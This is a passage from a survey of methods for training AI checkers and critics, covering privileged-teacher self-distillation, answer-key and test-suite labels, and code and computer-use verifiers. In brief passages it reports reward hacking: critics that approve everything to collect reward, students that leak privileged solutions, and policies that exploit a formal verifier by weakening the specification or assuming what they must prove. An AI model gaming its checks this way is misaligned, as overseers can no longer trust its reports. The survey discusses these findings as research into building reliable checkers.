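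A user who gets that answer knows how much to doubt the program. But the checker cannot tell the 30 failures from the 70 successes. Whether it accepts everything or rejects everything, its balanced accuracy is 50%. A critic that has to name a fault must guess. If it flags capital letters every time, it is wrong about 70 customers. If it flags 30 programs at random, about 21 of the flags are false and it misses about 21 of the real failures.

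Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, calculate how much of the teacher's signal the student cannot learn. The loss that remains after perfect training equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's output and the privileged information, given what the student sees. This loss is 0.88 bits per program for the sorting programs and zero for the off-by-one error.

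Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already encountered this limit. In one of their artificial experiments, x* is the clean data and x is the same data with heavy noise added. The teacher was 90% accurate, an ordinary model 68% and the distilled student 70%, which was not a significant improvement over the ordinary model. Their formulas imply that no rule based on x can exceed 75% accuracy, however it is trained.

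In two more of their experiments, x* revealed which three of the 50 numbers determined the label. When the three were the same for every example, distillation raised accuracy from 89% to 97%. When they varied at random from one example to the next, accuracy was 55% without distillation and 56% with it. A teacher's hint can therefore transfer if it expresses a rule that holds across programs, such as "check the upper limit". A hint that only marks line 14 of one program is unlikely to help with the next, unless something in the code shows why line 14 matters.

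Imitating the average of the teacher's choices can do real harm when the student has to act. Weihs and colleagues give the example of a row of doors. The first door needs a code, which the student can discover by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2 and the rest give a penalty of 2, but only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher picks one of the last three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. Weihs and colleagues propose that the student imitate the teacher only in situations where it can reproduce the teacher's choice, and use ordinary reinforcement learning everywhere else.

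A student can also fail to learn something it could easily do. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the task is to produce a row of T coin flips that are all the same. The student flips at random and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten flips. The teacher sees the last flip of the student's attempt and repeats it in every position, so it always succeeds. But the student can't see its last flip in advance, so at each position the teacher's advice appears to be heads half the time and tails half the time. The student already flips that way, so training changes nothing. It could succeed every time by repeating its own first flip, but it doesn't learn to do this from the teacher.

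### A language model as its own teacher

In 2026 privileged teachers became popular for training language models to reason. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced on-policy self-distillation, the method described earlier in which one model is both student and teacher. The student writes an attempt y at a problem x, and the teacher, which also has a reference solution r, only scores that attempt token by token. In the version that most later studies use, the teacher is frozen and the student minimizes

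```
average over x and y of    (1/|y|) · Σ_t  KL( q_t ‖ p_t )

p_t = student's probabilities for token t, given x and the attempt so far
q_t = teacher's probabilities for token t, given x, r and the attempt so far
```

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. "On-policy" means that the attempts come from the student, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. It also gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole attempt.

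The averaging limit applies at every token. A problem may have one solution by algebra and another by geometry, and the teacher favors whichever is in its prompt. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that the resulting gap between teacher and student does not depend on the student's parameters, so training cannot close it. The paper attributes leakage, in which students start to write as if they could see the solution, to this gap. *CEPO* (2026) reports that after training with self-distillation or a related method, models did worse on four of five benchmarks than they had before.

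Hossain and colleagues measured how much the teacher gains from seeing the reference solution. They cut off a student's attempts partway and let the model continue with or without the solution. The model was the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. So the teacher has the most to offer on failed attempts, where it relies on information that the student will never have. About 70% of the training was on failed attempts.

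The benefit of self-distillation also shrank as models grew, from 3.05 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 at 8 billion. When Hossain and colleagues instead used the answer key to choose which attempts to train on, mostly those that had reached the right answer, the gains were between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every size. In this version, the teacher saw another of the student's own attempts, usually a failed one, in place of the reference solution.

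Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, got a similar result when they gave the teacher the model's own shortest correct attempt. At 8 billion parameters, this scored 0.8 points higher than giving the teacher the reference solution, but the reference solution worked better for smaller models.

### Taking the solution away

A student may improve on the untrained model without having learned anything from the solution, so the obvious control is to train in exactly the same way but with no solution in the teacher's prompt. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) runs this control on AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 mathematics problems. Each problem has six reference views, which all contain the same correct answer but differ in how much of the reasoning they include. Another control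 gives the teacher the answer to a different problem.

It may seem odd that a teacher without a solution can teach a copy of itself anything. With identical settings the loss would indeed start at zero. But Qwen3 can either reason at length before it answers, which is called thinking mode, or answer directly. In this experiment the teacher was in thinking mode while the student wrote its training attempts in direct mode, so the two still disagreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested the 1.7-billion-parameter student in thinking mode on 384 new problems:

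| Teacher's reference | Average tokens | Gain over untrained model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 |
| Answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Ordered key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

A teacher that sees no reference still produces more than half of the best gain, and one that sees a wrong answer does nearly as well as one that sees none. Showing the teacher the polished solution adds 1.3 points, but that difference is no longer statistically significant when corrected for testing six views. The full trace is over nine times as long as the polished solution and no more useful.

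The references had some value. When Zhang and colleagues replaced two of the views with text of the same length about another problem, accuracy fell by about two points, though they trained only one model for each comparison. Halfway through training, SmolLM3, a model from a different family, scored two points higher with the full trace than with reference-free training. By the end, every version of SmolLM3 they compared was worse than the untrained model.

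Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, ran the same kind of control on three sizes of Qwen3. When the teacher was in thinking mode and the student in direct mode, average accuracy on competition problems rose from 53.5% to 56.2% if the teacher saw the solution and to 55.4% if it did not. When both were in thinking mode, accuracy fell to 50.7% even though the teacher saw the solution. In longer runs on two models, accuracy in both mathematics and programming generally declined as training continued.

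*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem, labelled as such. At 1.7 billion parameters, this worked about as well as the matching solution. At 8 billion, with both copies in direct mode, accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 28% to 45% with the matching solution and to 56% with the unrelated one. The choice of unrelated text still mattered, because physics solutions made the model much worse. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a teacher with no reference at all reduced accuracy from 23% to about 1%. So a worked solution in the prompt strongly affects the teacher's behavior, but much of that effect has little to do with the problem at hand.

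### Moving away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, offer an explanation for some of these results. They trained Qwen3 models in direct mode on the plain loss above. The students moved closer to the teacher, as intended, but got worse. The smallest model's answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. This is probably because a teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need to explore, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", and the student learns to avoid them too.

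Zhao and colleagues' original method had produced gains, but it uses a modified loss that caps each token's contribution, and the cap matters a great deal. Suppose the next token can only be "so" or "wait". The student gives each 50%, and the teacher gives "so" 80% and "wait" 20%. The contributions to the KL divergence are 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.38 for "so" and 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.18 for "wait". With a cap of 0.05, a common setting, the contribution of "so" is held constant at 0.05 and has no gradient. The student can then lower the loss only through the "wait" term, by making "wait" more likely.

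The formula from He and colleagues gives an effective target of 40% for "so" and 60% for "wait" in this example. The loss pushes the student away from the teacher, though it is meant to pull the student closer. In their runs, which used a much tighter cap than this example, the distance between student and teacher grew throughout training. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 26% to 50%, and its answers more than doubled in length. Hossain and colleagues independently found that a capped token's pull changes direction, and that a cap of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the upward pull in their data.

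He and colleagues then deliberately pushed students away from the teacher. In the two-token example, their strongest version sets targets of 20% for "so" and 80% for "wait". A gentler version brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 74%. The strongest version reached 72% when the teacher saw solutions to other, randomly chosen problems. For more than 91% of the tokens the teacher clearly affected, it shifted the probabilities in the same direction whether or not the solution was relevant. But students trained with the strongest version eventually wrote until they ran out of space and scored zero.

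These gains are probably smaller than they look. He and colleagues kept thinking mode off throughout, whereas *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the untrained 8-billion-parameter model at 75% on the same contest, evidently with thinking on. Pushing the student away from the teacher seems to have restored an ability the model already had. That still supports the main claim, because it means the student did not have to learn any mathematics from the solutions.

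In their other important test, He and colleagues used a separate, stronger teacher, which had more than thinking habits to pass on. Seeing the solutions made this teacher slightly less effective. It raised the smallest student's average on seven benchmarks from 35.6% to 53.6% without the solutions, and to 51.2% with them.

A shorter reference may do less harm. Tian and colleagues compared full solutions with short hints, such as the name of a method or the problem's category. For the two larger Qwen3 models, the best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the bare answer scored within 0.2 points of the full solution. The smallest model did best with the full solution. A hint of 20 or 30 words leaves the student room to find its own solution, and it resembles the narrow vocabulary that Vapnik and Izmailov wanted from a teacher.

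### Where privileged teachers do help

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from agent tasks. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips and handle customer service requests by calling software tools. The privileged information was a record of a stronger model's actions on the same task, such as looking up a customer by name and then opening an order. The record left out the stronger model's reasoning, which companies often hide.

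The main method, π-Distill, trains the teacher and the student together with shared parameters. The teacher is rewarded for completing the task and penalized, again through a KL divergence, for straying from what the student would do. The student learns from the teacher's successful attempts. π-Distill outperformed the usual industry method of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when that method had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. Self-distillation combined with a task reward also outperformed the industry method in some cases. The improvements extended to tool-use tasks outside the training set.

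*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares 16 kinds of privileged information on three agent benchmarks and finds that detailed records and stronger sources generally give larger gains. Good privileged information still helped when the researchers added reinforcement learning. Models that reason at length benefited less consistently, which agrees with the mathematics results.

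Several differences might account for the better results. The records came from a more capable model, so they contained skills that the student lacked, whereas a self-teacher starts with the same skills as its student. In Penaloza and colleagues' experiments, training also included a reward for finishing the task, which can correct the student when imitation leads to mistakes. An agent can also often obtain the privileged information by acting. For example, a student that doesn't know a customer's order number can learn to look it up. The π-Distill penalty helps by discouraging the teacher from doing things that the student could not imitate. Robert and Qader conclude from their review that the harm in other settings comes from the nature of the privileged information, not from self-distillation itself.

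### What a checker study would have to compare

All of these language-model experiments train solvers, which write solutions or carry out tasks. None of them tests whether a privileged teacher produces a better checker, and the results for checkers could be better or worse than for solvers. The averaging limit matters less for a checker that outputs only a probability, because the average is the correct probability. It may matter more for a checker that reasons in writing, because finding a fault takes the kind of exploration that He and colleagues saw disappear, and a teacher that has already read the failed test does not need to search for the bug.

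A convincing experiment would train several checkers on the same programs, with the same computing budget and with teacher and student in the same thinking mode. One checker would learn from verdicts alone. The others would each have a teacher that sees either nothing extra, the output of a test the program failed, or the output of a test that a different program failed. The mismatched output should come from a program with the same verdict, so that it still reveals that the program being checked is wrong and misleads only about why. For programs that passed every test, the teachers would see only that fact.

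The researchers would then remove all the tests and compare balanced accuracy on new programs. They should repeat the comparison with several amounts of training data, since any advantage may appear only when data are scarce. They should also report results for faults visible in the code separately from results for violations of unstated rules. If the checker trained on matching test output beats the one trained on mismatched output on the visible faults, it has learned something from the explanation of the failure. If the two perform equally well and both beat the checker trained on verdicts alone, the explanation added nothing and the developer did not need to collect it.

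## Turning answer keys and hidden tests into a trained checker

Checkers are usually trained more simply than in the experiment just described. They learn only from whether each answer matched the answer key or passed the tests, with no explanation of what went wrong. If the tasks in use are the same as in training, researchers can measure how much less accurate the checker is than the key or tests, because they still have them and can grade the checker against them.

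### Checkers trained on final answers

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2021 with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had about 7,500 school-level training problems with known answers. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the answer key showed which ended in the right number. A second model, the checker, then learned to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, given only the problem and the solution. On new problems, the first model again wrote 100 solutions to each, and the checker picked one. With 6 billion parameters each, the two models together did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

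Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the checker.

The labels are also flawed because the key covers only the final number. Suppose Ann buys 2 apples and 2 pears every day, and the question is how many pieces of fruit she buys in 5 days. One solution reads "2 × 2 = 4 a day, and 4 × 5 = 20". The answer is right, but the solution multiplies apples by pears instead of adding them, which would give the wrong total if she bought 3 pears a day. Because the final number matches the key, the solution is labeled correct, and the checker learns to accept the method.

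### Labels for single steps

*Math-Shepherd*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of answer key to label each step of a solution. After step i, a language model known as the completer continues the solution N times. The label depends on how many of the continuations reach the known answer a*:

```
soft label of step i  =  (1/N) · Σ_j 1[ a_j = a* ]
hard label of step i  =  1 if a_j = a* for at least one j, otherwise 0
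```

Here a_j is the final answer of continuation j, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A process reward model then learns to predict the labels from the problem and the steps so far. In use, it does not need the completer or the answer key. It rates a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step.

With N = 8 and invented counts, three ways to begin the fruit problem might get these labels:

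| First step | Is it right? | Continuations that reach 20 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 a day | Yes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 = 4 a day | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 2 = 5 a day | No | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

The multiplication gets a perfect score because it happens to produce the right number. The arithmetic error in the last row gets a perfect hard label because two of the eight continuations correct it.

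The label estimates how likely this completer is to finish correctly from this point. A stronger completer repairs more bad steps, so the labels become more lenient. A weak one may fail eight times after a good step in a hard problem. Formal tools such as Lean, Z3 and Isabelle can label the logic of a step directly, but only if the step is written in a formal language.

Even so, the labels were useful. Training against the *Math-Shepherd* checker raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Also using the checker to choose among the trained model's answers raised accuracy to 43.5%.

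### Rewarding verdicts and repairs

A critic also has to write something that helps to fix the answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT learned this from people's ratings of its critiques, but Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, needed only an answer key for the reinforcement learning. The policy answers a question. The critic judges each step, gives a verdict on the final answer and suggests changes. The policy, which stays fixed throughout, then writes a second answer. Since the key can mark both answers, it provides two rewards for the critic:

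```
verdict reward   =  1 if the critic's verdict on the first answer agrees with the key, otherwise 0
revision reward  =  1 if the second answer is correct, otherwise 0
```

Stage one uses the verdict reward alone. Stage two maximizes the revision reward plus a multiple of the verdict reward, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the stage-one critic.

The revision reward alone may look sufficient, since the purpose of a critique is a better answer. But it ignores the verdict:

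| First answer | Critic's verdict | Second answer | Verdict reward | Revision reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong, with poor advice | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct by luck | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Wrong, but the policy ignores it | Correct | 0 | 1 |

A critic can also earn most of the revision reward by approving everything. The 3-billion-parameter policy solves about 66% of GSM8K, the word-problem dataset from the 2021 paper, on its first try. Approving those answers is safe, and successful repairs are much rarer. When Xi and colleagues trained critics on the revision reward alone, the critics became too conservative, preserving correct answers but fixing few wrong ones.

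Another version gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became correct and 0.2 when a correct answer stayed correct. With those critics, more wrong answers became correct, but more correct answers also became wrong. In every version without a verdict reward, the critics got better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other.

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the smaller critic's verdicts were right 68.2% of the time after stage one. A second stage without the verdict reward and the KL penalty lowered this to 61.6%, while the full second stage raised it to 69.9%.

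For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Xi and colleagues report gains of 9.02% in domain and 5.70% out of domain. These are percentage points of the policy's accuracy after revision, compared with one answer and no critic. They are averages over the first three and the last two rows of this table:

| Dataset | No critic | Critic before reinforcement learning | Critique-RL | Critique-RL with the key available in use |
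|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 59.4% | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| SVAMP | 80.3% | 83.0% | 89.7% | – |
| TheoremQA | 19.4% | 20.5% | 21.4% | – |

"Out of domain" here means datasets that contributed no training problems. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, much like GSM8K. TheoremQA contains harder questions from mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. Both have answer keys, so neither is an oracle-free domain. The average gain of 5.70 points combines 9.4 points on SVAMP's familiar-looking problems with 2.0 on TheoremQA's unfamiliar ones.

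In a separate experiment with a stronger reasoning model as the policy, the critic's verdicts were right 93% of the time on MATH problems but only 51% of the time on TheoremQA. The policy's first answers on TheoremQA were right only 22% of the time, so a critic that rejected everything would have been right 78% of the time. The critic from before reinforcement learning was right 24% of the time, which suggests that it accepted almost everything. Yet revising with that critic raised the policy's accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 8.8 for the fully trained one. Most of the improvement probably came from the chance to try again rather than from the critic's judgement.

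The last column of the table gives the most direct measurement of how much performance drops without the answer key. In that column, the key determines whether an answer is correct, and the critic only has to give advice. Withholding the key in use lowers the score by 2.7 points on GSM8K, 4.7 on MATH and 12.6 on AQuA. The drop on AQuA may be larger because knowing that a multiple-choice answer is wrong also rules out one of the options.

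### Code checkers that run no code

For programs, the equivalent of an answer key is a test suite. Using one requires working tests and a safe place to run untrusted code. An execution-free reward model is a checker that learns from test results during training but, when used, only reads the code.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, built one for programming-contest problems. They first trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with carefully verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote along the way. A program that passed every test counted as correct and any other program as wrong. The checker r then learned from pairs of programs for the same problem q, one correct (c⁺) and one wrong (c⁻), by minimizing

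```
− log σ( r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻) )
```

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct program scores much higher. Some of the wrong programs were solutions to a different problem, which discourages the checker from approving any code that looks competent.

Given one correct and one wrong program, the checker scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Among a group of attempts at one problem, the program it scored highest was correct 79.8% of the time. Both figures come from programs written for DeepCoder, the dataset that supplied the checker's training data, so they probably overstate its accuracy on other data.

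In the more demanding comparison, the checker replaces real tests in training new policies. The figures below are average accuracy on four coding benchmarks, which Zhu and colleagues scored by running tests.

| Training problems | Size of policy | Reward from real tests | Reward from the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8 billion | 37.0% | 38.6% |
| DeepCoder | 14 billion | 39.1% | 43.4% |
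| KodCode | 8 billion | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| KodCode | 14 billion | 37.7% | 39.4% |
| rStarCoder | 8 billion | 35.4% | 36.1% |
| rStarCoder | 14 billion | 38.4% | 40.6% |

A checker that imitates the tests can train a policy better than the tests themselves, partly because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, the tests give each of them 0 and the policy learns nothing, whereas the checker can still rate a near miss above a hopeless attempt. Zhu and colleagues credit the gains to these finer scores.

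Another likely reason for KodCode and rStarCoder is that their tests are machine-made, while the checker learned from DeepCoder's better tests. When the researchers instead trained a checker on KodCode's verdicts and used it on rStarCoder, the new policy's accuracy on Codeforces contest problems was 11.6%, compared with 16.0% using the DeepCoder-trained checker. A checker's quality depends on the tests it learned from, and developers can train one on good tests from one collection of problems and use it in place of weak tests in another.

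Strict labels helped too. Counting a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests lowered average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 38.6% to 37.9%.

Two older checkers did worse than real tests on DeepCoder, with averages of 29.3% and 33.2% for the smaller policy. A checker that doesn't run the code may give a high score to plausible code that isn't valid Python. CodeScaler therefore passes each program through a parser first and gives invalid code a reward of 0. A parser is a very weak oracle, but developers can still run it when the checker is in use.

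A bug fix in a real software project is harder to judge than a contest program. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a checker on records of AI agents attempting such fixes. They labeled the records using the tests that each fix was supposed to make pass. The checker reads the whole record and answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

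Given a successful and an unsuccessful attempt, the checker ranked them correctly between 75% and 78% of the time, depending on which model had made the attempts. That is less accurate than real execution, which defines the right ranking, but the checker was still useful for best-of-N selection on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Choosing among 32 attempts raised one model's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger model's from 67.0% to 74.6%. The checker, which reads the code, did better than the best rival method that wrote and ran its own tests. Those tests were of doubtful quality, and that method reached 54.6% and 67.6%.

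A checker limited to 32,000 tokens could score only one in eight of the stronger model's attempts, because the records of the rest were too long to fit. Extending the limit to 256,000 tokens raised the success rate of best-of-32 selection from 67.4% to 74.4%.

When used as the training reward, the checker was a weaker substitute for tests than CodeScaler was. The policy learned faster at first with the checker alone than with real tests, but improved less later. Adding the checker's score to the test result worked best, reaching 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

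Shum and colleagues also found that a checker's success at best-of-N selection is a poor guide to its success as a reward. Two early checkers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The failed checker was worse at ranking attempts below the top one, and its probabilities were about three times as far from the actual success rates. These flaws matter more in reinforcement learning, which uses every score, than in selection, which uses only the highest.

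Checkers can also judge the tests themselves. *RM-RF* (2026) predicts, without running anything, whether a generated unit test will work, exercise more of the code and catch more planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, was 0.69 out of 1. That would be good enough for filtering large numbers of generated tests, but a developer should still run the ones that remain.

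### Judging with and without a reference answer

Many questions have a known answer, but a script cannot check a response against it. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, looked at exam questions from school mathematics and from university subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Only 60.3% of the mathematics answers and 45.4% of the university answers were a single number or expression that simple rules could match. For the rest, they gave a language model the response and the expert's reference answer and asked whether the two agreed.

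When shown the reference answer, two quite different models, GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, nearly always gave the same verdict. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for the other subjects, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Both models could still be wrong when they agree, but a later version of the work, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), also reports high agreement with human evaluators.

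In these experiments, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, so it only had to check whether two answers matched, without assessing the reasoning. Su and colleagues argue that judging without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in a solution.

*No Free Labels*, a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues, compares language-model judges with and without reference answers, using responses that human experts had marked. Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Expert-written references largely removed this weakness. The questions a judge cannot answer are often the ones where a user most wants a second opinion.

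In the olympiad results from Xu and colleagues, models missed most of the errors in their own solutions, which fits the same pattern. A misunderstanding that led a model to a wrong solution was likely to also lead the model to judge that solution correct.

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts from the large judge. The small judge still needs the reference. But a developer could delete the reference from each example and train a checker to predict the verdict from the question and the response alone. A judge that can read free-form references would then serve as the oracle for subjects that have answer keys but no script to apply them.

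### What a passing test leaves open

Studies report the error rate of a test suite either as the share of wrong programs that pass or as the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two are easy to confuse, but the second is what matters to a developer who labels passing programs as correct.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, on the average problem, 8.27% of wrong programs passed all the tests. After the researchers generated more tests for 257 problems, this fell to 2.11%. Extra tests can't let more wrong programs through, but they can reject correct ones. On 134 of the problems, the new tests rejected some solutions that the researchers had accepted as correct.

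*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that 4 of 216 repaired programs (1.85%) were wrong, among those that passed the tests but differed from the known solution. Xu and colleagues found a much higher share, 20% to 67%, partly because they used only the public tests that come with a problem, which are less thorough.

The policy's ability also matters a great deal. The results of Xu and colleagues for a 4-billion-parameter model on two collections of contest problems make this clear:

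| | CodeContests | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass the public tests | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| Passing programs that are wrong | 20.7% | 64.5% |

The tests are almost equally strict on the two collections, but the model solves about 25% of the CodeContests problems on one try and, as the published figures imply, only about 6% of the TACO problems. Out of 100 programs for CodeContests, about 25 are correct and pass. Of the 75 wrong ones, 8.7%, or 6 to 7 programs, also pass, so about a fifth of the passing programs are wrong. Out of 100 programs for TACO, about 6 correct ones and about 11 wrong ones pass.

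Balanced accuracy does not reveal this problem. A checker that predicted the TACO tests perfectly would accept every correct program and reject 88% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 94%, but nearly two thirds of the programs it accepted would be wrong.

Such labels are especially harmful because their errors are systematic. If no test for the second-largest number contains repeated values, `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes every time. The checker is then trained on hundreds of examples in which code with this bug is labeled correct, and learns to accept it.

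*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the tests in real software projects can also reject correct fixes, because they may be too specific or unrelated to the issue. A policy can exploit a formal verifier by weakening the specification or assuming what it has to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* uses an audit to catch both.

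### Learning from failures only

If rejections are reliable and acceptances are not, a developer can train on the rejections alone. Xu and colleagues do this for a policy, with a method they call Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO. For each failed answer, the policy minimizes

```
w · (2/β) · log( 1 + (p / p₀)^β )
```

where p is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the failed answer becomes less likely. The pressure also weakens as it does so. With β = 1, the push on an answer that has become 20 times less likely than it was originally is only about a tenth of the initial push.

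The weight w is the share of the policy's attempts at the same problem that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, w is 1/4. If none passed, w is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Making all 16 failures less likely would not show the policy what to write instead. Passing answers affect only this weight, and the method never rewards them directly.

On CodeContests, the effect depended on how many tries the policy had:

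| Chance of at least one correct program | 1 try | 16 tries | 512 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary training on passes and failures | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Training on failures only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Ordinary training is much better for a user who wants a single answer, even though about a fifth of the programs that passed before training were wrong. NOPO produces a more varied pool that is more likely to contain a correct program, which makes a good checker more valuable for finding it.

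A checker trained on plain pass and fail labels estimates the probability that a program passes the tests. If the tests never reject a correct program, that probability is at least as high as the probability that the program is correct, so the checker's rejections deserve more trust than its acceptances. A developer could treat failed programs as wrong and passing ones as unlabeled, and spend the budget for expert review or extra tests on the passing ones.

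### Checkers that gather their own evidence

All of the checkers above judge a fixed piece of text. If that text lacks the evidence of an error, even a perfectly trained checker can only give the average error rate for texts like it. A checker that can look for more evidence does not have this limit.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built such a checker for computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate ordinary software through its windows and menus. Screenshots often don't show the fact that decides whether the agent succeeded, such as whether it saved a file. A script can usually check this, but someone has to write a separate script for each task. These scripts serve as the oracle during training, but the checker doesn't have access to them in use.

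VeriCUA consists of two models, a judge and a probe. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It lists the conditions for success and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the judge cannot reach a verdict, the probe opens the software and inspects the unresolved conditions. The judge then updates its list and may send the probe back once more. For example, if the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, the judge can ask the probe to look for a slide without notes and stop as soon as the probe finds one.

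Only the judge is trained, first by imitating successful checks by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, and then by reinforcement learning. Skipping the probe raises the reward for a correct verdict and lowers it for a wrong one. Reaching no verdict gets the lowest reward. Each finished task allows only one training attempt, because the probe's clicks change the state of the software, and repeating the agent's work may not reproduce the state it left.

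The main test was OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A 4-billion-parameter judge matched the scripts' verdicts 73.73% of the time before training, 79.41% after imitation and 82.00% after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 reached 81.88% as the judge without special training. When Wang and colleagues took the probe away from the trained judge, agreement fell to 74.09%, so almost all of the improvement depended on new evidence from the probe.

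Training mainly improved the judge's questions. In one task, the agent had to disable a feature named Presenter Console. The trained judge's question named the menu that contained the setting, and the probe confirmed it in two steps. An untrained judge's question named only the condition, and the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting.

Wang and colleagues then tested the judges on phone apps and websites without further training. Each new environment had its own probe, and scripts again provided the correct verdicts.

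| Size of judge | Phone apps, before and after training | Websites, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 73.50% → 77.50% | 61.50% → 62.75% |
| 2 billion | 65.00% → 72.50% | 55.00% → 62.00% |
| 1 billion | 58.75% → 75.50% | 40.50% → 62.25% |

Each of the two environments contributed only 100 recorded attempts, so the largest judge's gain on websites is about one more correct verdict in 100, which is weak evidence of transfer. The smallest judge improved a great deal, but it started below 50%, which suggests that many of its early runs ended without a usable verdict. Learning to finish the procedure is a real improvement, though less interesting than learning to judge websites. All three judges reached about the same level on websites and were still wrong more than a third of the time.

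The trained judge was still useful as a reward. Wang and colleagues used it to train an agent on 206 desktop tasks that each used a single application, then tested the agent on those tasks and on 74 others that required several applications. After this training, the agent solved 132 of the 280 tasks when given four tries at each, compared with 123 before training and 128 after training with the untrained judge. On the tasks with several applications, it solved 17, up from 13.

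## What an oracle's verdicts can guarantee in a new domain

The VeriCUA judges were trained on desktop tasks and were still wrong about more than a third of website tasks. Researchers could measure this only because scripts supplied the correct verdicts for the website tasks too. In a domain without such scripts, a developer would want a guarantee in advance. Learning theory offers some guarantees, but most assume the tasks stay the same.

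### From average accuracy to rejecting every wrong solution

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that read a solution one step at a time. For each step, the checker answers yes if the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and no otherwise. It accepts the solution if every answer is yes. The main results assume that the developer chooses the checker from a class H of candidates, one of which is always right.

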